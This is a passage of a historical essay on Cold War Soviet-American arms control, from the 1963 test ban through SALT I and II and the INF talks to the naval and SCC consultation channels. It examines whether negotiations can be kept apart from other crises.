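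Both leaders nevertheless had reasons to want a treaty. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and he was particularly worried about China getting them. Khrushchev was worried about West Germany. The Geneva conference ended early in 1962 without a treaty, but the two leaders kept bargaining by letter. In *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), dated 28 September, Khrushchev took up an American suggestion that they try to reach agreement by 1 January. He noted "with satisfaction" that Kennedy now seemed willing to combine a treaty against tests in the air, in space and under water with a temporary halt to underground tests. In the Miller Center's *Meeting on the Soviet Union on 29 September 1962*, Kennedy reads that line aloud to his advisers. On 16 October he learned that there were Soviet missiles in Cuba.

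Many people have thought that the missile crisis helped to produce the test ban treaty, and the two leaders encouraged the idea. On 28 October, as the crisis ended, Kennedy wrote to Khrushchev that "perhaps now, as we step back from danger", they could make real progress on disarmament, and he gave priority to a test ban (State Department, *Editorial Note*). Khrushchev answered in December that with Cuba out of the way they could solve the "far simpler question" of testing, according to a note attached to a letter from Kennedy. In *Kennedy, Khrushchev, and the test ban*, Glenn Seaborg, who was close to the talks as chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, dates the growth of trust between the two men from the peaceful end of the crisis.

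The timing doesn't fit very well, though. The two sides were already bargaining seriously in September, and after the crisis they got stuck on inspections, just as they had before it. Khrushchev offered two or three a year. The Americans had treated eight to ten as enough to deter cheating, and Kennedy would have considered six or even five, but the two sides never agreed on a number. Khrushchev told the British ambassador that the scientists who favoured inspection wanted to bring spies into the Soviet Union. He gave a better reason in his memoirs, where he wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

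The two sides resolved this by leaving underground tests out of the ban. On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev told British and American envoys in Moscow that he would allow no inspections at all. They replied that their governments would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which needed no inspections, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting. The negotiators initialled a treaty ten days later, and the three governments signed it on 5 August. Washington had suggested a ban of this kind in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and Khrushchev had rejected it out of hand until the late spring of 1963. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is a poor explanation for his change of mind, because he went on rejecting the ban for months afterwards.

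Two later events fit better. On 10 June Kennedy promised in a speech that the United States would not be the first to resume tests in the atmosphere. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech, Khrushchev told the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, that it was the best statement by any president since Roosevelt. Meanwhile the Soviet quarrel with China was getting worse, and a Chinese delegation was in Moscow attacking Soviet policy while Harriman was there. Harriman believed that Khrushchev wanted the treaty to isolate Beijing. The historian Gordon Chang argues that Kennedy, too, pursued the test ban to divide the two communist powers, although Wang (2020) notes that later historians have revised this argument. The crisis probably made both leaders keener on a treaty, and the quarrel with China then gave Khrushchev a reason to settle for a more limited one.

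Moscow also tried linkage during those final weeks, seeking to tie the test ban to a non-aggression pact between East and West. The Western envoys professed interest in the pact but kept to the test ban, and Khrushchev signed without the pact. If he meant this demand as a threat, it was an empty one because he wanted the treaty.

The 1963 agreement is not an example of talks kept apart from the dispute over Cuba, because the leaders had settled the worst of that dispute nine months before they signed.

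### Prague and the lost fifteen months

In July 1968 President Lyndon Johnson announced that the two superpowers had agreed to discuss limits on strategic weapons, meaning long-range nuclear missiles and bombers and the defences against them. The White House was about to announce when the talks would open when Soviet-led troops invaded Czechoslovakia on the night of 20 August. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, had asked to see Johnson that evening. He got an appointment at once because, according to *Letter From President Nixon to Secretary of Defense Laird* (Nixon, 1969), Johnson thought he was coming to set the date of a summit. Dobrynin had come to tell him about the invasion. The announcement never went out, and according to Garrity and Mahan's *Nixon and Arms Control*, the political fallout kept the talks from opening as planned.

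Johnson wanted these talks, but a leader's stake in an agreement was not enough to save them. In the earlier game's terms, the Soviet Union was the side that wanted to act, and it valued control of Czechoslovakia more than it feared losing the talks. The United States then had to decide whether to punish it. The United States would lose little by calling off the talks, because they had not begun, no drafts existed, and no halt in testing or deployment depended on them. Going ahead would have been hard, since Johnson would have had to meet the Soviet leaders while their tanks were in Prague. He was also about to leave office and could not promise that his successor would continue the talks.

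The talks opened in Helsinki on 17 November 1969, almost fifteen months after the invasion of Czechoslovakia. The invasion explains only the first five months of the delay. Nixon took office on 20 January 1969, and within two weeks he was writing that the Soviets were pressing him to begin and that he might deliberately wait. In May, however, Ambassador Llewellyn Thompson told Dobrynin that Washington hoped to discuss a date and place soon. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, pointed out to the president that Thompson had said this before Nixon had decided how to proceed, according to the source notes in the State Department's *Establishment of the Kissinger–Dobrynin Channel*. Washington said in June that it was ready, but Moscow took until October to settle a date. Nixon was therefore responsible for perhaps five months of the delay and Moscow for about four.

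The invasion did affect those later months indirectly. Without it, Nixon would probably have inherited talks already under way, and breaking them off would have been much harder than declining to start them.

### Nixon's letter of 4 February 1969

Nixon rejected insulation in a secret letter he sent to both Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird and Secretary of State William Rogers. He wrote that the Johnson administration had believed it should pursue agreement wherever the two sides had a common interest and try to "insulate it as much as possible" from conflicts elsewhere. Nixon accepted this for cultural and scientific exchanges, but he believed that on the most important subjects, confrontation in one place and real cooperation in another "cannot long be sustained simultaneously".

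He worried that Moscow would use arms talks as a "safety valve", behaving as badly as it liked in the Middle East or Vietnam while the talks kept the Americans from getting too angry. He pointed out that disarmament talks had followed within nine months of the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, and that the two sides had been exploring a summit just before the invasion of Czechoslovakia. He therefore thought the decision on when to begin strategic arms talks should depend partly on progress in the Middle East and in the Paris negotiations on Vietnam, and that the United States should, at least in public, keep open the possibility of having no talks at all.

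Two days after Nixon sent the letter, Kissinger explained the reasoning behind it to reporters. In the 1950s, he said, people had argued that political settlements must come before arms control. Then a school of arms controllers, including Kissinger, had treated the arms race as a largely separate problem. He now thought they had gone too far. He could think of very few incidents in the previous twenty years in which the balance of arms had raised the danger of war, but a great many in which political quarrels had.

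Nixon soon softened this position. On 19 February he told congressional leaders that progress on political questions was not "a condition" of progress on arms. He said much the same to President Charles de Gaulle in Paris, adding that an arms agreement on its own would create a "euphoria of peace". These denials helped him, because a formal condition would have obliged him to refuse talks if Moscow did not meet it, while a vague connection let him delay talks for as long as that seemed useful and then begin them.

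In the letter, Nixon also conflated a prediction with a policy. If cooperation couldn't survive confrontation elsewhere, the talks would fail without any threat from him, so he needed a policy of linkage only if they might otherwise succeed.

### What linkage was meant to buy

Nixon chiefly wanted help with Vietnam, where more than 500,000 American military personnel were serving when he took office. He told the congressional leaders that if Moscow stopped its aid to North Vietnam, or to Israel's more aggressive neighbours, those conflicts would shrink until they needed no American intervention. He and Kissinger assumed that Moscow wanted an arms agreement badly enough to make concessions for it. Soviet leaders also saw an agreement as a concession they could offer, because they expected Washington to want one in return for accepting better Soviet relations with Western Europe.

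Soviet leaders responded with linkage of their own. Kissinger writes in *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations* that Dobrynin's reports from 1969 show they regarded the Vietnam war as a way to put pressure on the United States. Later, when Nixon wanted a summit, they made it depend on progress in the Berlin talks, an idea Dobrynin's memoirs attribute to Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko. Kissinger considers this a major miscalculation. The West German parliament would not ratify its new treaties with the Soviet Union and Poland without an agreement on access to Berlin, and the United States could hold up that agreement.

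The strategic arms talks (SALT) continued through all of this, alternating between Helsinki and Vienna, even though President Nixon had written that cooperation and confrontation could not last together. Neither side suspended them in September 1970, when Soviet-armed Syrian troops invaded Jordan and the Americans found that Moscow was building a submarine base in Cuba. They also survived the war between India and Pakistan in December 1971, when the superpowers backed opposite sides.

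By 1971 the purpose of linkage had reversed. In 1969 Nixon had meant to use arms talks to get help on political questions. A staff member's memoir, quoted in the State Department's *A Key Point in Our Relationship*, recalls that in January 1971 Kissinger planned to conclude the Berlin negotiations and rescue SALT through his private channel with Dobrynin, while signalling to China that Washington was ready for a significant move. Garrity and Mahan, working from Nixon's secret White House recordings, find that Kissinger treated Moscow's anxiety over Berlin as leverage for an arms agreement. He was prepared to stall the Berlin talks even if that brought down the West German government.

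The recordings also show why Nixon now wanted the agreement so much. He faced re-election in 1972, opposition to the Vietnam war was growing, and he often talked about the credit Kennedy had won with the test-ban treaty, though he thought little of the treaty itself. He was anxious that Rogers and the official negotiators not get the credit this time. In one conversation he played down the political value of SALT, then told his chief of staff that he had done so deliberately and that it was "enormously important".

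The bargain took shape in the private channel. The Soviet Union wanted a treaty on anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which shoot down incoming warheads, and to leave offensive missiles until later. Washington insisted on dealing with both, because the Soviet Union was building offensive missiles fast and the American ABM programme was the main thing the United States had to trade. In January 1971 Kissinger proposed an ABM agreement together with a freeze on new land-based missiles. Moscow agreed in principle in February but did not accept the main terms until late April. Nixon and the Soviet government announced the breakthrough on 20 May. The powers agreed on access to Berlin in September, and in October the two governments announced a summit in Moscow.

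Moscow got the ABM treaty it had asked for, with no expiry date, but had to accept a five-year freeze on additional offensive missiles. It also got the Berlin agreement that its German treaties depended on, and a joint statement on the principles of international conduct. It kept arming North Vietnam throughout.

### The harbours and the summit

In the spring of 1972 North Vietnam used those arms in a huge offensive against the South. Nixon resumed bombing the North and, on 8 May, two weeks before the Moscow summit, announced that the United States was mining North Vietnamese harbours. Soviet leaders had to decide whether to receive a president who was attacking their ally. They received him on 22 May, and on 26 May Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, signed SALT I.

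Kissinger gives two reasons why Moscow did not cancel the summit. Nixon had visited Beijing in February, and the Soviet leaders needed their own summit to balance it. The German treaties were also still awaiting ratification, and a crisis with Washington might have prevented it. The treaties cannot fully explain the decision, because the West German parliament passed them on 17 May and Moscow could still have cancelled after that. Kissinger's account of Soviet motives also flatters his own strategy. Dobrynin's memoirs, written from the Soviet side, describe a divided leadership. The defence minister, Andrei Grechko, and the head of state, Nikolai Podgorny, opposed receiving Nixon. Those in favour argued, among other things, that cancelling would give North Vietnam a veto over Soviet relations with the United States.

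This is the best case of insulation in the period. The dispute over Vietnam got sharply worse, and the United States did not stop the mining to save the summit, yet the two sides still reached a major new agreement. The case passes the strongest of the three tests because the Soviet Union had more to lose by walking out than by tolerating the mining. Both leaders had spent over a year on the bargain, and by May most of it was ready to sign. Johnson had no comparable bargain in August 1968.

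The case would be less clear evidence that rival states can keep talks apart from their other disputes if Moscow saved the summit by putting pressure on Hanoi. Kissinger comes close to claiming that it did. He argues that Nixon's visit showed Hanoi how isolated it was and "almost certainly contributed" to the later breakthrough in the Vietnam negotiations.

That claim is central to a long argument over whether linkage worked. Mahan (2006), in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1969–1976*, treats Nixon's insistence on linkage as one reason to document his dealings with Moscow on a world scale, and Nixon and Kissinger certainly thought in terms of linkage. Kissinger argues in its defence that they surrounded the Soviet Union with so many things it wanted that by 1972 it had too much to lose by quarrelling. He concedes that Nixon's original hope of getting Moscow to press North Vietnam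 into a settlement was "premature". The State Department had always disliked linkage and preferred to conduct each negotiation on its own merits.

The sceptics are more convincing on the promise of 1969. Delaying the arms talks did not stop Soviet weapons from reaching North Vietnam, and three years later those weapons were supporting a major offensive. Kissinger has a stronger case on the summit, since Soviet interests in Germany and China do seem to have persuaded Brezhnev to go ahead with it. But Nixon had described a different kind of linkage in his letter, warning Moscow that it would lose cooperation if it sought confrontation. In May 1972 Washington was the one that chose confrontation, by mining North Vietnam's harbours, and Moscow decided to cooperate anyway.

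SALT I set up a standing commission to deal with questions about compliance, and the summit produced an agreement to prevent incidents at sea between the two navies. The freeze on offensive missiles was due to run out in 1977, and the two governments hoped to replace it with a fuller treaty, SALT II.

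## When a crisis turns opinion at home: Soviet-American arms control, 1979 to 1985

The two governments took seven years after SALT I to agree on SALT II. President Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed it in Vienna on 18 June 1979. It put equal ceilings on both sides' long-range missiles and bombers and was meant to last until the end of 1985. The US Senate never approved it, although Carter and Soviet leaders still wanted it. Soviet leaders considered its ratification the ultimate test of American intentions, according to the diplomat Jack Matlock in *The End of Détente and the Reformulation of American Strategy*. Game-theory models in which one state threatens another can't explain a failure like this, because they treat each government as a single player that can carry out whatever it decides.

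Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes negotiation between states as a two-level game. A leader bargains with the foreign government and also with the legislators, agencies, interest groups and voters at home who can block the result. Putnam calls their consent ratification, whether it is formal or informal, and calls the set of deals they would ratify a win-set. A deal has to be in both countries' win-sets. When a leader promises something and then can't get it ratified, Putnam calls this "involuntary defection", as distinct from deliberate cheating. The foreign government may not be able to tell the difference, because a leader who no longer wants the deal has good reason to blame the legislature.

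An outside crisis can shrink a win-set, the range of deals that could be ratified at home, even when the terms of the deal stay the same. An American treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, or 67 if all 100 vote. If 70 support it and an invasion elsewhere leads four of them to withdraw their support, the treaty fails, even though the president, the foreign leader and most of the Senate still want it.

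### The brigade in Cuba

Moscow itself helped delay SALT II. After Washington announced in December 1978 that it would recognise the People's Republic of China, Soviet leaders showed their annoyance by postponing the Vienna summit. Oyos (1996), in *Jimmy Carter and SALT II*, estimates that Carter lost three or four months, which he could have spent winning over senators. If the Senate had taken up the treaty earlier, it might have voted before the crises of autumn and winter 1979.

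Carter tried to keep the treaty apart from other disputes. He pressed on with it while the Soviet Union was intervening in Africa, though some of his officials wanted progress to depend on Soviet restraint there. Critics in Congress linked the subjects anyway, and a president can't stop senators from doing that when they vote on a treaty.

In the spring of 1979 Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, ordered a secret review of Soviet and Cuban military cooperation. It identified a Soviet unit of 2,500 men in Cuba as a "combat brigade", and somebody leaked the finding to a senator who opposed the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *As in '79, Treaty Foes Resort to Red Herrings*. Matlock notes that the unit had been there for years without American objection. Intelligence agencies had not reported it because nobody had told them to look for it.

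Late in August Frank Church, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, called a press conference and insisted that the Soviet brigade leave Cuba, saying the Senate would not approve SALT otherwise. Church was one of the treaty's main supporters, but he faced a hard fight for re-election in Idaho. The brigade stayed, and on 1 October Carter told the country that Moscow called it a training centre and had promised not to change its function. One of his advisers admitted that Cuba had never been a serious foreign policy problem but had become "a major domestic problem", according to Time's *Getting rid of the issue, if not the Soviet brigade*.

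J. Philip Rogers, writing in Purvis and Baker's *Legislating Foreign Policy* (1984), thinks SALT II lost momentum more than votes over the Soviet brigade in Cuba, although Senator Russell Long cited the brigade when he came out against the treaty. Public support was already falling before the brigade became an issue. Platt (1982), in *The Politics of Arms Control and the Strategic Balance*, cites NBC News and Associated Press polls that show support dropping from 72 per cent in April to 50 per cent in July and 43 per cent in September. The brigade can explain at most the last 7 points of that 29-point fall. Platt blames the administration for much of the rest. Its officials had spent two years presenting SALT II as a small step towards a better treaty, which drew attention to SALT II's faults and gave supporters of arms control little to fight for.

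Matlock writes that Soviet leaders took the uproar for a calculated attempt to sabotage ratification. They were probably wrong, since the uproar badly hurt a president who had staked a good deal on the treaty. But a president who couldn't control the Senate must have looked to them much like one who didn't want to, which is the confusion Putnam describes.

### The count before Afghanistan

The invasion of Afghanistan prevented the ratification of SALT II only if enough senators would have voted for the treaty beforehand, and the Senate never held that vote.

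The treaty's prospects in the Senate looked poor. Rogers reports that the Foreign Relations Committee approved it by only 9 votes to 6, with 20 conditions attached. On the Armed Services Committee, ten of the seventeen members backed a report against it. The Republican leader, Howard Baker, had already announced his opposition, which Time's *Baker balks on SALT II, and Byrd flies off to Moscow* called a serious blow. The Democratic leader, Robert Byrd, said in late October that he was inclined to support the treaty and predicted a vote that year, according to Guidry (1979), in *SALT Survives Tough Test, Picks Up Support of Byrd*. *Senate SALT Debate Not Seen Likely to Begin This Year* later reported that he expected no final vote until well into 1980, an election year.

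In mid-December Carter was still answering the doubts of 19 senators. If all 19 had voted no, opponents would have needed only 15 more to reach the 34 votes needed to block the treaty. But some of the 19 may have been bargaining. In his *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty Letter to 19 Members of the Senate* (1979), Carter thanked them for praising his administration's statements on its five-year defence programme. Oyos says the White House had promised more defence spending partly to win the military's support for the treaty. *The Ratification Premium*, a later article on hawks and doves, argues that presidents with a dovish reputation can escape its disadvantages by making deals with other politicians.

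General Edward Rowny, who had left the American SALT delegation and campaigned against the treaty, gave the most specific figure for its support in the Senate. In the US Army Corps of Engineers' oral history *Edward L. Rowny*, he recalled that it had about 55 votes, 12 short of the 67 it needed. Two senior Soviet officials, who thought the invasion was a grave mistake, also doubted afterwards that the Senate would have ratified the treaty if the invasion had not happened. But Oyos thinks the outcome was "too close to call", and Platt believes that better political management might have saved the treaty. It was probably short of votes in December, but senators who had said what they wanted in return for their support could still have come round.

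### What the invasion changed

Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in late December 1979. On 3 January, Carter asked Senate Majority Leader Byrd to delay debate on the SALT II treaty. The White House (1980) said Carter still believed that ratification was in the national interest but thought it "inappropriate at this time" for the Senate to consider the treaty. He didn't withdraw it, and it stayed on the Senate's calendar.

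*Arms Pact Outlook Called Dim Anyway* (Mohr, 1980) reported wide agreement in Washington by then that the Senate would reject SALT II if it debated the treaty soon. Mohr also reported that informal polls of uncommitted senators had shown that defeat was a serious possibility before the invasion, and even before Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in November. Democratic leaders wanted Carter to ask for the delay so that Republicans couldn't claim to have forced it. Baker, who thought the treaty should have depended on Soviet behaviour all along, said the administration had now "embraced linkage in a lavish way". Ronald Reagan, then running for president, said the crisis had given Carter a convenient way to avoid losing.

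Carter seems to have shelved the treaty more because he lacked the votes than because he was unwilling to pursue it. He did want to punish Moscow, and shelving the treaty could have been another penalty alongside restricting trade, cutting exchanges and calling for a boycott of the Moscow Olympics. But in June 1980, with Soviet troops still in Afghanistan, his secretary of state, Edmund Muskie, said the administration was planning to revive the treaty, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *After Vance speech; Senate still doesn't savor SALT treaty*.

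The invasion seems to have changed senators' calculations more than it changed opinion of the treaty. Among people who knew about the treaty, Gallup found roughly equal numbers of supporters and opponents in both September 1979 and March 1980. But to support it, a senator who had been undecided in the autumn would now have had to vote for an agreement with Moscow while Soviet troops were fighting in Afghanistan.

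The treaty did not restrain Moscow either, because Soviet leaders did not foresee that they could lose it by sending in the troops. According to Matlock, they did not consult their experts on the United States beforehand, and Carter's reaction surprised them.

### Limits without a treaty

Reagan had criticised SALT II during the campaign, and a poll soon after his victory in November 1980 found that 64 per cent of Americans agreed with him that Washington should scrap it and start again. Carter listed the advantages of honouring the treaty's terms when the two met that month, according to a State Department note, and Reagan went on to honour them. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* points out that a state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it must still avoid acts that would defeat its purpose. That duty is loose, however, and Reagan could have ended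 it by announcing that the United States would not ratify.

Both states kept to the SALT II limits until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II* (2022). Compliance was not perfect. Reagan accused Moscow of violations in 1984 and 1985, and Moscow denied them. In May 1986, after the treaty's expiry date had passed, he announced that it would no longer restrict American forces, and that November the United States exceeded one of the treaty's limits.

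The SALT II ceilings lasted partly because keeping to them required no vote. A president only had to avoid building or keeping too many weapons, and could watch whether Moscow did the same. Oyos argues that the treaty also helped each side's planners learn what the other had. Because SALT II was never ratified, it failed the test of reaching new agreements, but it largely passed the test of whether the two sides still carried out what they had agreed.

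In 1987 the Senate tried to bring Reagan back within the limits. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Votes for Compliance With SALT II* (1987) reported that senators voted 55 to 44 against setting aside a proposal that would have forced him to observe key parts of the treaty. By coincidence, Rowny had also counted 55 votes for the treaty in 1979, which was too few to approve a treaty but enough to win an ordinary vote.

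### Flight 007

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, a passenger jet that had strayed into Soviet airspace. All 269 people aboard died, including an American congressman. Reagan called it a "crime against humanity" in a television address on 5 September (reproduced by Alpha History). American and Soviet negotiators still began a new round of talks in Geneva five days after the attack, according to Time's *Reagan and Andropov joust over arms control*.

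The talks concerned intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF), mainly missiles that could strike targets across Europe. The Soviet Union had been deploying a new missile of this type, the SS-20, since 1976. In 1979 NATO decided to deploy American missiles in Western Europe in response unless negotiations made them unnecessary, and formal talks began in November 1981. The first American missiles were due at the end of 1983.

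Reagan was an unlikely president to protect these talks. At his first press conference he had said that he believed in "linkage" and that negotiators had to take account of "other things that are going on". His chief INF negotiator, Paul Nitze, had been a prominent opponent of SALT II. But two days after the attack, in his *Radio Address to the Nation on the Soviet Attack* (1983), Reagan urged people to deal with Moscow in a "calm, controlled" way. He met Nitze the same day to reaffirm his commitment to the talks. In a statement on 21 September, he said that one of his first decisions after the attack had been to continue pursuing arms control.

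A document in the Reagan Library, apparently a draft of the television address, gives his reasons. Arms reductions were most important for keeping the peace, so Nitze had gone back to Geneva. Secretary of State George Shultz would still meet Foreign Minister Gromyko in Madrid, because Washington should not miss a chance to put its views directly to Soviet decision-makers. Reagan wrote in his memoirs that the attack showed how badly the world needed nuclear arms control. If Soviet pilots had mistaken an airliner for a military plane, he reasoned, an officer with nuclear weapons might make a similar mistake. This is close to Schelling's argument for cooperation between enemies, though Reagan may have found it easier to put it this way years later.

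Reagan had another reason to stay in the talks, even though American anger gave him a reason to leave. He only hinted at it in his September statement, by listing his consultations with NATO allies and Japan. The allies had accepted the new missiles on the understanding that Washington would also negotiate. Many Europeans were protesting against the missiles, and Moscow was trying hard to persuade them that Reagan threatened nuclear war. If he had called Nitze home, allied governments would have found the missiles harder to justify to their publics.

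Reagan did cut some lesser ties, suspending talks on several smaller arrangements and refusing to renew an agreement on cooperation in transport. In 1969 Nixon had wanted to spare the lesser ties instead.

Many conservatives wanted Reagan to do more. In *The KAL 007 Massacre*, the Heritage Foundation described his response as "tough talk but modest actions" and asked how far the United States could trust arms agreements with a government that behaved this way. Reagan's own language helped these critics. In his radio address of 17 September 1983, he hoped history would record that "this time the world did not go back to business as usual", but the negotiators in Geneva carried on much as before.

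Senator Jesse Helms took the complaint to the Senate on 15 September, proposing amendments to a resolution condemning the attack. One asked the president to reappraise all relations with Moscow, including arms control. The Senate set it aside by 69 votes to 26, according to Voteview's *98th Congress > Senate > Vote 236* (1983). Another asked for a report on whether Moscow was keeping its arms agreements. The Senate set that aside by only 50 to 45, according to Voteview's *98th Congress > Senate > Vote 237* (1983). Baker made both motions to set the amendments aside. He had wanted SALT II to depend on Soviet behaviour, but he was now majority leader and had a president of his own party to protect.

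The talks passed the meetings test. Neither side made concessions over the airliner to keep them going, and the Soviet government continued to deny wrongdoing. But the two sides had been close to deadlock before the attack, and the round produced no agreement.

### The walkout of November 1983

The talks broke down less than three months later over the missiles under negotiation. On 22 November the West German parliament voted to accept the American missiles. The first ones arrived the next day, and the Soviet delegation walked out.

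Moscow had mainly wanted the talks to prevent this deployment, either through a bargain or by encouraging Europeans to reject it. Once the West German parliament voted, staying in Geneva could no longer do that, and might have looked like accepting the missiles. Brezhnev's successor, Yuri Andropov, said the Soviet Union would return only if NATO restored the situation that existed before the missiles arrived.

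The walkout is poor evidence on whether arms talks can be kept apart from other disputes, because the quarrel was over the missiles themselves. Its effects on other talks are more relevant. In December the Soviet side also let the START talks on long-range weapons and the Vienna talks on conventional forces in Europe lapse by refusing to set dates for the next rounds. Neither was about the new missiles. The Vienna talks resumed in March 1984, but START did not. One possible reason is that the new missiles could reach Soviet territory, so Moscow saw them as part of the strategic balance. Another is that suspending START was a more alarming protest than suspending the Vienna talks.

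In the summer of 1984 Moscow began to look for a way to return to arms control talks. In June it proposed negotiations on weapons in space, hoping to stop the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile defence programme Reagan had announced in March 1983. Washington accepted but said it would also discuss offensive missiles, and the plan stalled. Reagan's landslide re-election in November ended any hope in Moscow of waiting for a more accommodating president. Later that month the two governments announced that Shultz and Gromyko would meet, and in January 1985 they agreed on new negotiations covering space weapons, long-range weapons and INF together.

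The negotiations opened in Geneva on 12 March 1985, the day after Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader. Moscow had already agreed to return in January, under Konstantin Chernenko. The suspension had lasted almost sixteen months, and all the American missiles were still in Europe, with more arriving. Moscow had dropped Andropov's condition in exchange for putting space weapons on the agenda.

### Why the treaty stalled and the talks went on

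SALT II stalled after a crisis elsewhere and the INF talks did not, and the most obvious difference is that only the treaty needed a Senate vote. Carter needed 67 senators to support the treaty publicly, while Reagan could continue the talks by sending Nitze back to Geneva. Carter's own record supports this explanation. In October 1980, with SALT II shelved since January and Soviet troops still in Afghanistan, his administration opened preliminary INF talks with Moscow, which did not require Senate approval.

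A government can cancel a dialogue more easily than a treaty, but domestic opponents have a harder time blocking a dialogue than a signed treaty. The American-Chinese AI dialogue has some protection because it needs no Senate vote, although Congress can disturb it in other ways, such as by pressing for tighter controls on chips. Commitments that skip ratification are also easier to abandon. Reagan could drop the SALT II limits in 1986 by announcing it, without the formal notice that a ratified treaty requires.

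Other differences between the cases could also explain the outcomes, and three cases are too few to tell which mattered. Reagan's reputation for toughness protected him from the charge of weakness, while by 1979 Carter was unpopular and many senators thought he was too eager for a treaty. The crises also differed in length, since the attack on the airliner was over in a night and the war in Afghanistan went on for years. If a Soviet fighter had shot down flight 007 while Carter was president, or if Reagan had needed the Senate to approve an INF treaty in the autumn of 1983, the result might have been different.

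All of this evidence about public anger also comes from democracies. Oyos notes that argument over arms control in Moscow stayed within the top ranks of the party, the military and the foreign ministry. Putnam's theory covers such groups, since generals can block a deal without a vote. But these cases show very little about how a crisis changes what those groups will accept.

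## Routine channels that outlast a breakdown in relations

The 1972 Moscow summit produced a standing commission on SALT I and an agreement between the two navies, and both gave Soviet and American specialists work to do every year. Leaders have to decide to seek a new agreement, but officers will attend meetings that are already scheduled unless somebody stops them. If that difference matters, existing duties should survive a crisis better than talks about new ones. They often have, but the exceptions include New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons.

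### The navies' annual review

As the Soviet navy grew in the 1960s, its ships and aircraft met American ones around the world and sometimes collided with them. The United States proposed talks on safety at sea in 1968, the Soviet Union accepted in 1970, and the two signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement on 25 May 1972. Moss writes for the U.S. Naval Institute that each navy agreed to use standard signals, to keep clear of aircraft carriers' flight operations, and not to stage mock attacks or shine spotlights on the other's bridge. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the two navies also give advance notice of some activities, report incidents through their attachés and meet once a year to review complaints.

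The yearly review nearly lapsed in the spring of 1980, four months after the invasion of Afghanistan. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, recounts that the USS Harlan County was watching Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea when Washington complained that Soviet ships and aircraft had broken the agreement six times in a week. Two more incidents followed. Admiral Thomas Hayward, the head of the US Navy, considered postponing the review, which was due in Moscow on 12 May. Pentagon officials had already considered delaying it or moving it to Vienna because of Afghanistan. But a legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, warned that Moscow could call a postponement a breach and demand to renegotiate the agreement. Cifrino also pointed out that the review existed to deal with violations, and the Americans, who now had several to raise, went to Moscow.

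The Americans showed their displeasure by cutting the visit from ten days to five and dropping the usual tour. Soviet officers were annoyed and kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan. When they came to Washington in 1981, they visited the Smithsonian museums and a home and garden store in Virginia, whereas in 1979 the Americans had taken them to New York and Newport.

The meetings still changed how the two navies behaved. Navy Secretary John Lehman said after the 1983 review that when the Americans raised a pattern of harassment, "those practices stopped". The Americans also changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers.

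Officials in Washington thought the talks lasted partly because they gave the Soviet navy status. In April 1981 the State Department told the White House that the two navies had held them every year "without fail", according to memos in the Reagan Library's *Navy* file. Another memo quotes Dennis Blair, who had attended a session, as saying that the Soviets valued the talks more than the Americans did because they were "a membership badge in the superpower navy club".

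In 1985 the American and Soviet navies missed a scheduled annual review for the first time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Skip Annual Talks With U.S. on Safety at Sea*. That March a Soviet sentry in East Germany had shot dead an American officer, Major Arthur Nicholson, and Moscow neither apologised nor paid compensation. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger dropped the social events from the review due in Washington, and the Soviets then decided not to come. Both sides still called the talks important and agreed to look for another date.

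Soviet officers had put up with much the same treatment from 1980 to 1983. They may have reacted differently this time because the Americans had tied it to a specific grievance, but accounts differ on when Moscow learned of the connection. According to the news report, the Pentagon announced it before the Soviets withdrew, while according to a Los Angeles Times editorial, *Weinberger Scuttles Sense*, Weinberger explained it only afterwards. Blair's remark suggests another reason. If the Soviets came largely for the recognition, Weinberger had removed part of what they came for when he took away the dinners and tours.

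The episode also suggests that specialists are not always the ones who protect a channel. In 1980 the admirals considered a delay, and a civilian department refused to approve it. In 1985, however, the navy wanted to keep the social programme, and Weinberger overruled it without consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

The agreement outlasted the Soviet Union. Moss mentions gaps of several years between reviews, but the two navies held one in 2017. They missed 2020 because of the pandemic and met again in 2021, as the U.S. Navy announced. Neither government appears to have announced a review since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

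### The commission that kept meeting

SALT I led the United States and the Soviet Union to set up a compliance body, the Standing Consultative Commission. Each government sent a commissioner, a deputy and a staff of military, diplomatic, scientific and intelligence experts. The commission's founding text, which the Federation of American Scientists has published, required at least two sessions a year and let either commissioner call an extra one. According to the CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)*, the two sides kept the proceedings private, and American officials believed this made the exchanges franker.

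The commission offers the best comparison between existing duties and new negotiations, because both faced the same crisis. Soviet negotiators stayed away from the missile talks from late 1983 until March 1985. The commission, meanwhile, met twice a year from 1972 on, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arms Treaty Foes Distort Soviet Record*. By 1986 it was on its 31st session, more than its founding text required.

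In June 1985, around the time the navies missed their review, the commissioners signed two "common understandings". One concerned the ABM treaty and the other a 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms ‘Understandings’*. This routine channel had produced new agreements, although by then the main arms negotiations had restarted and relations were improving.

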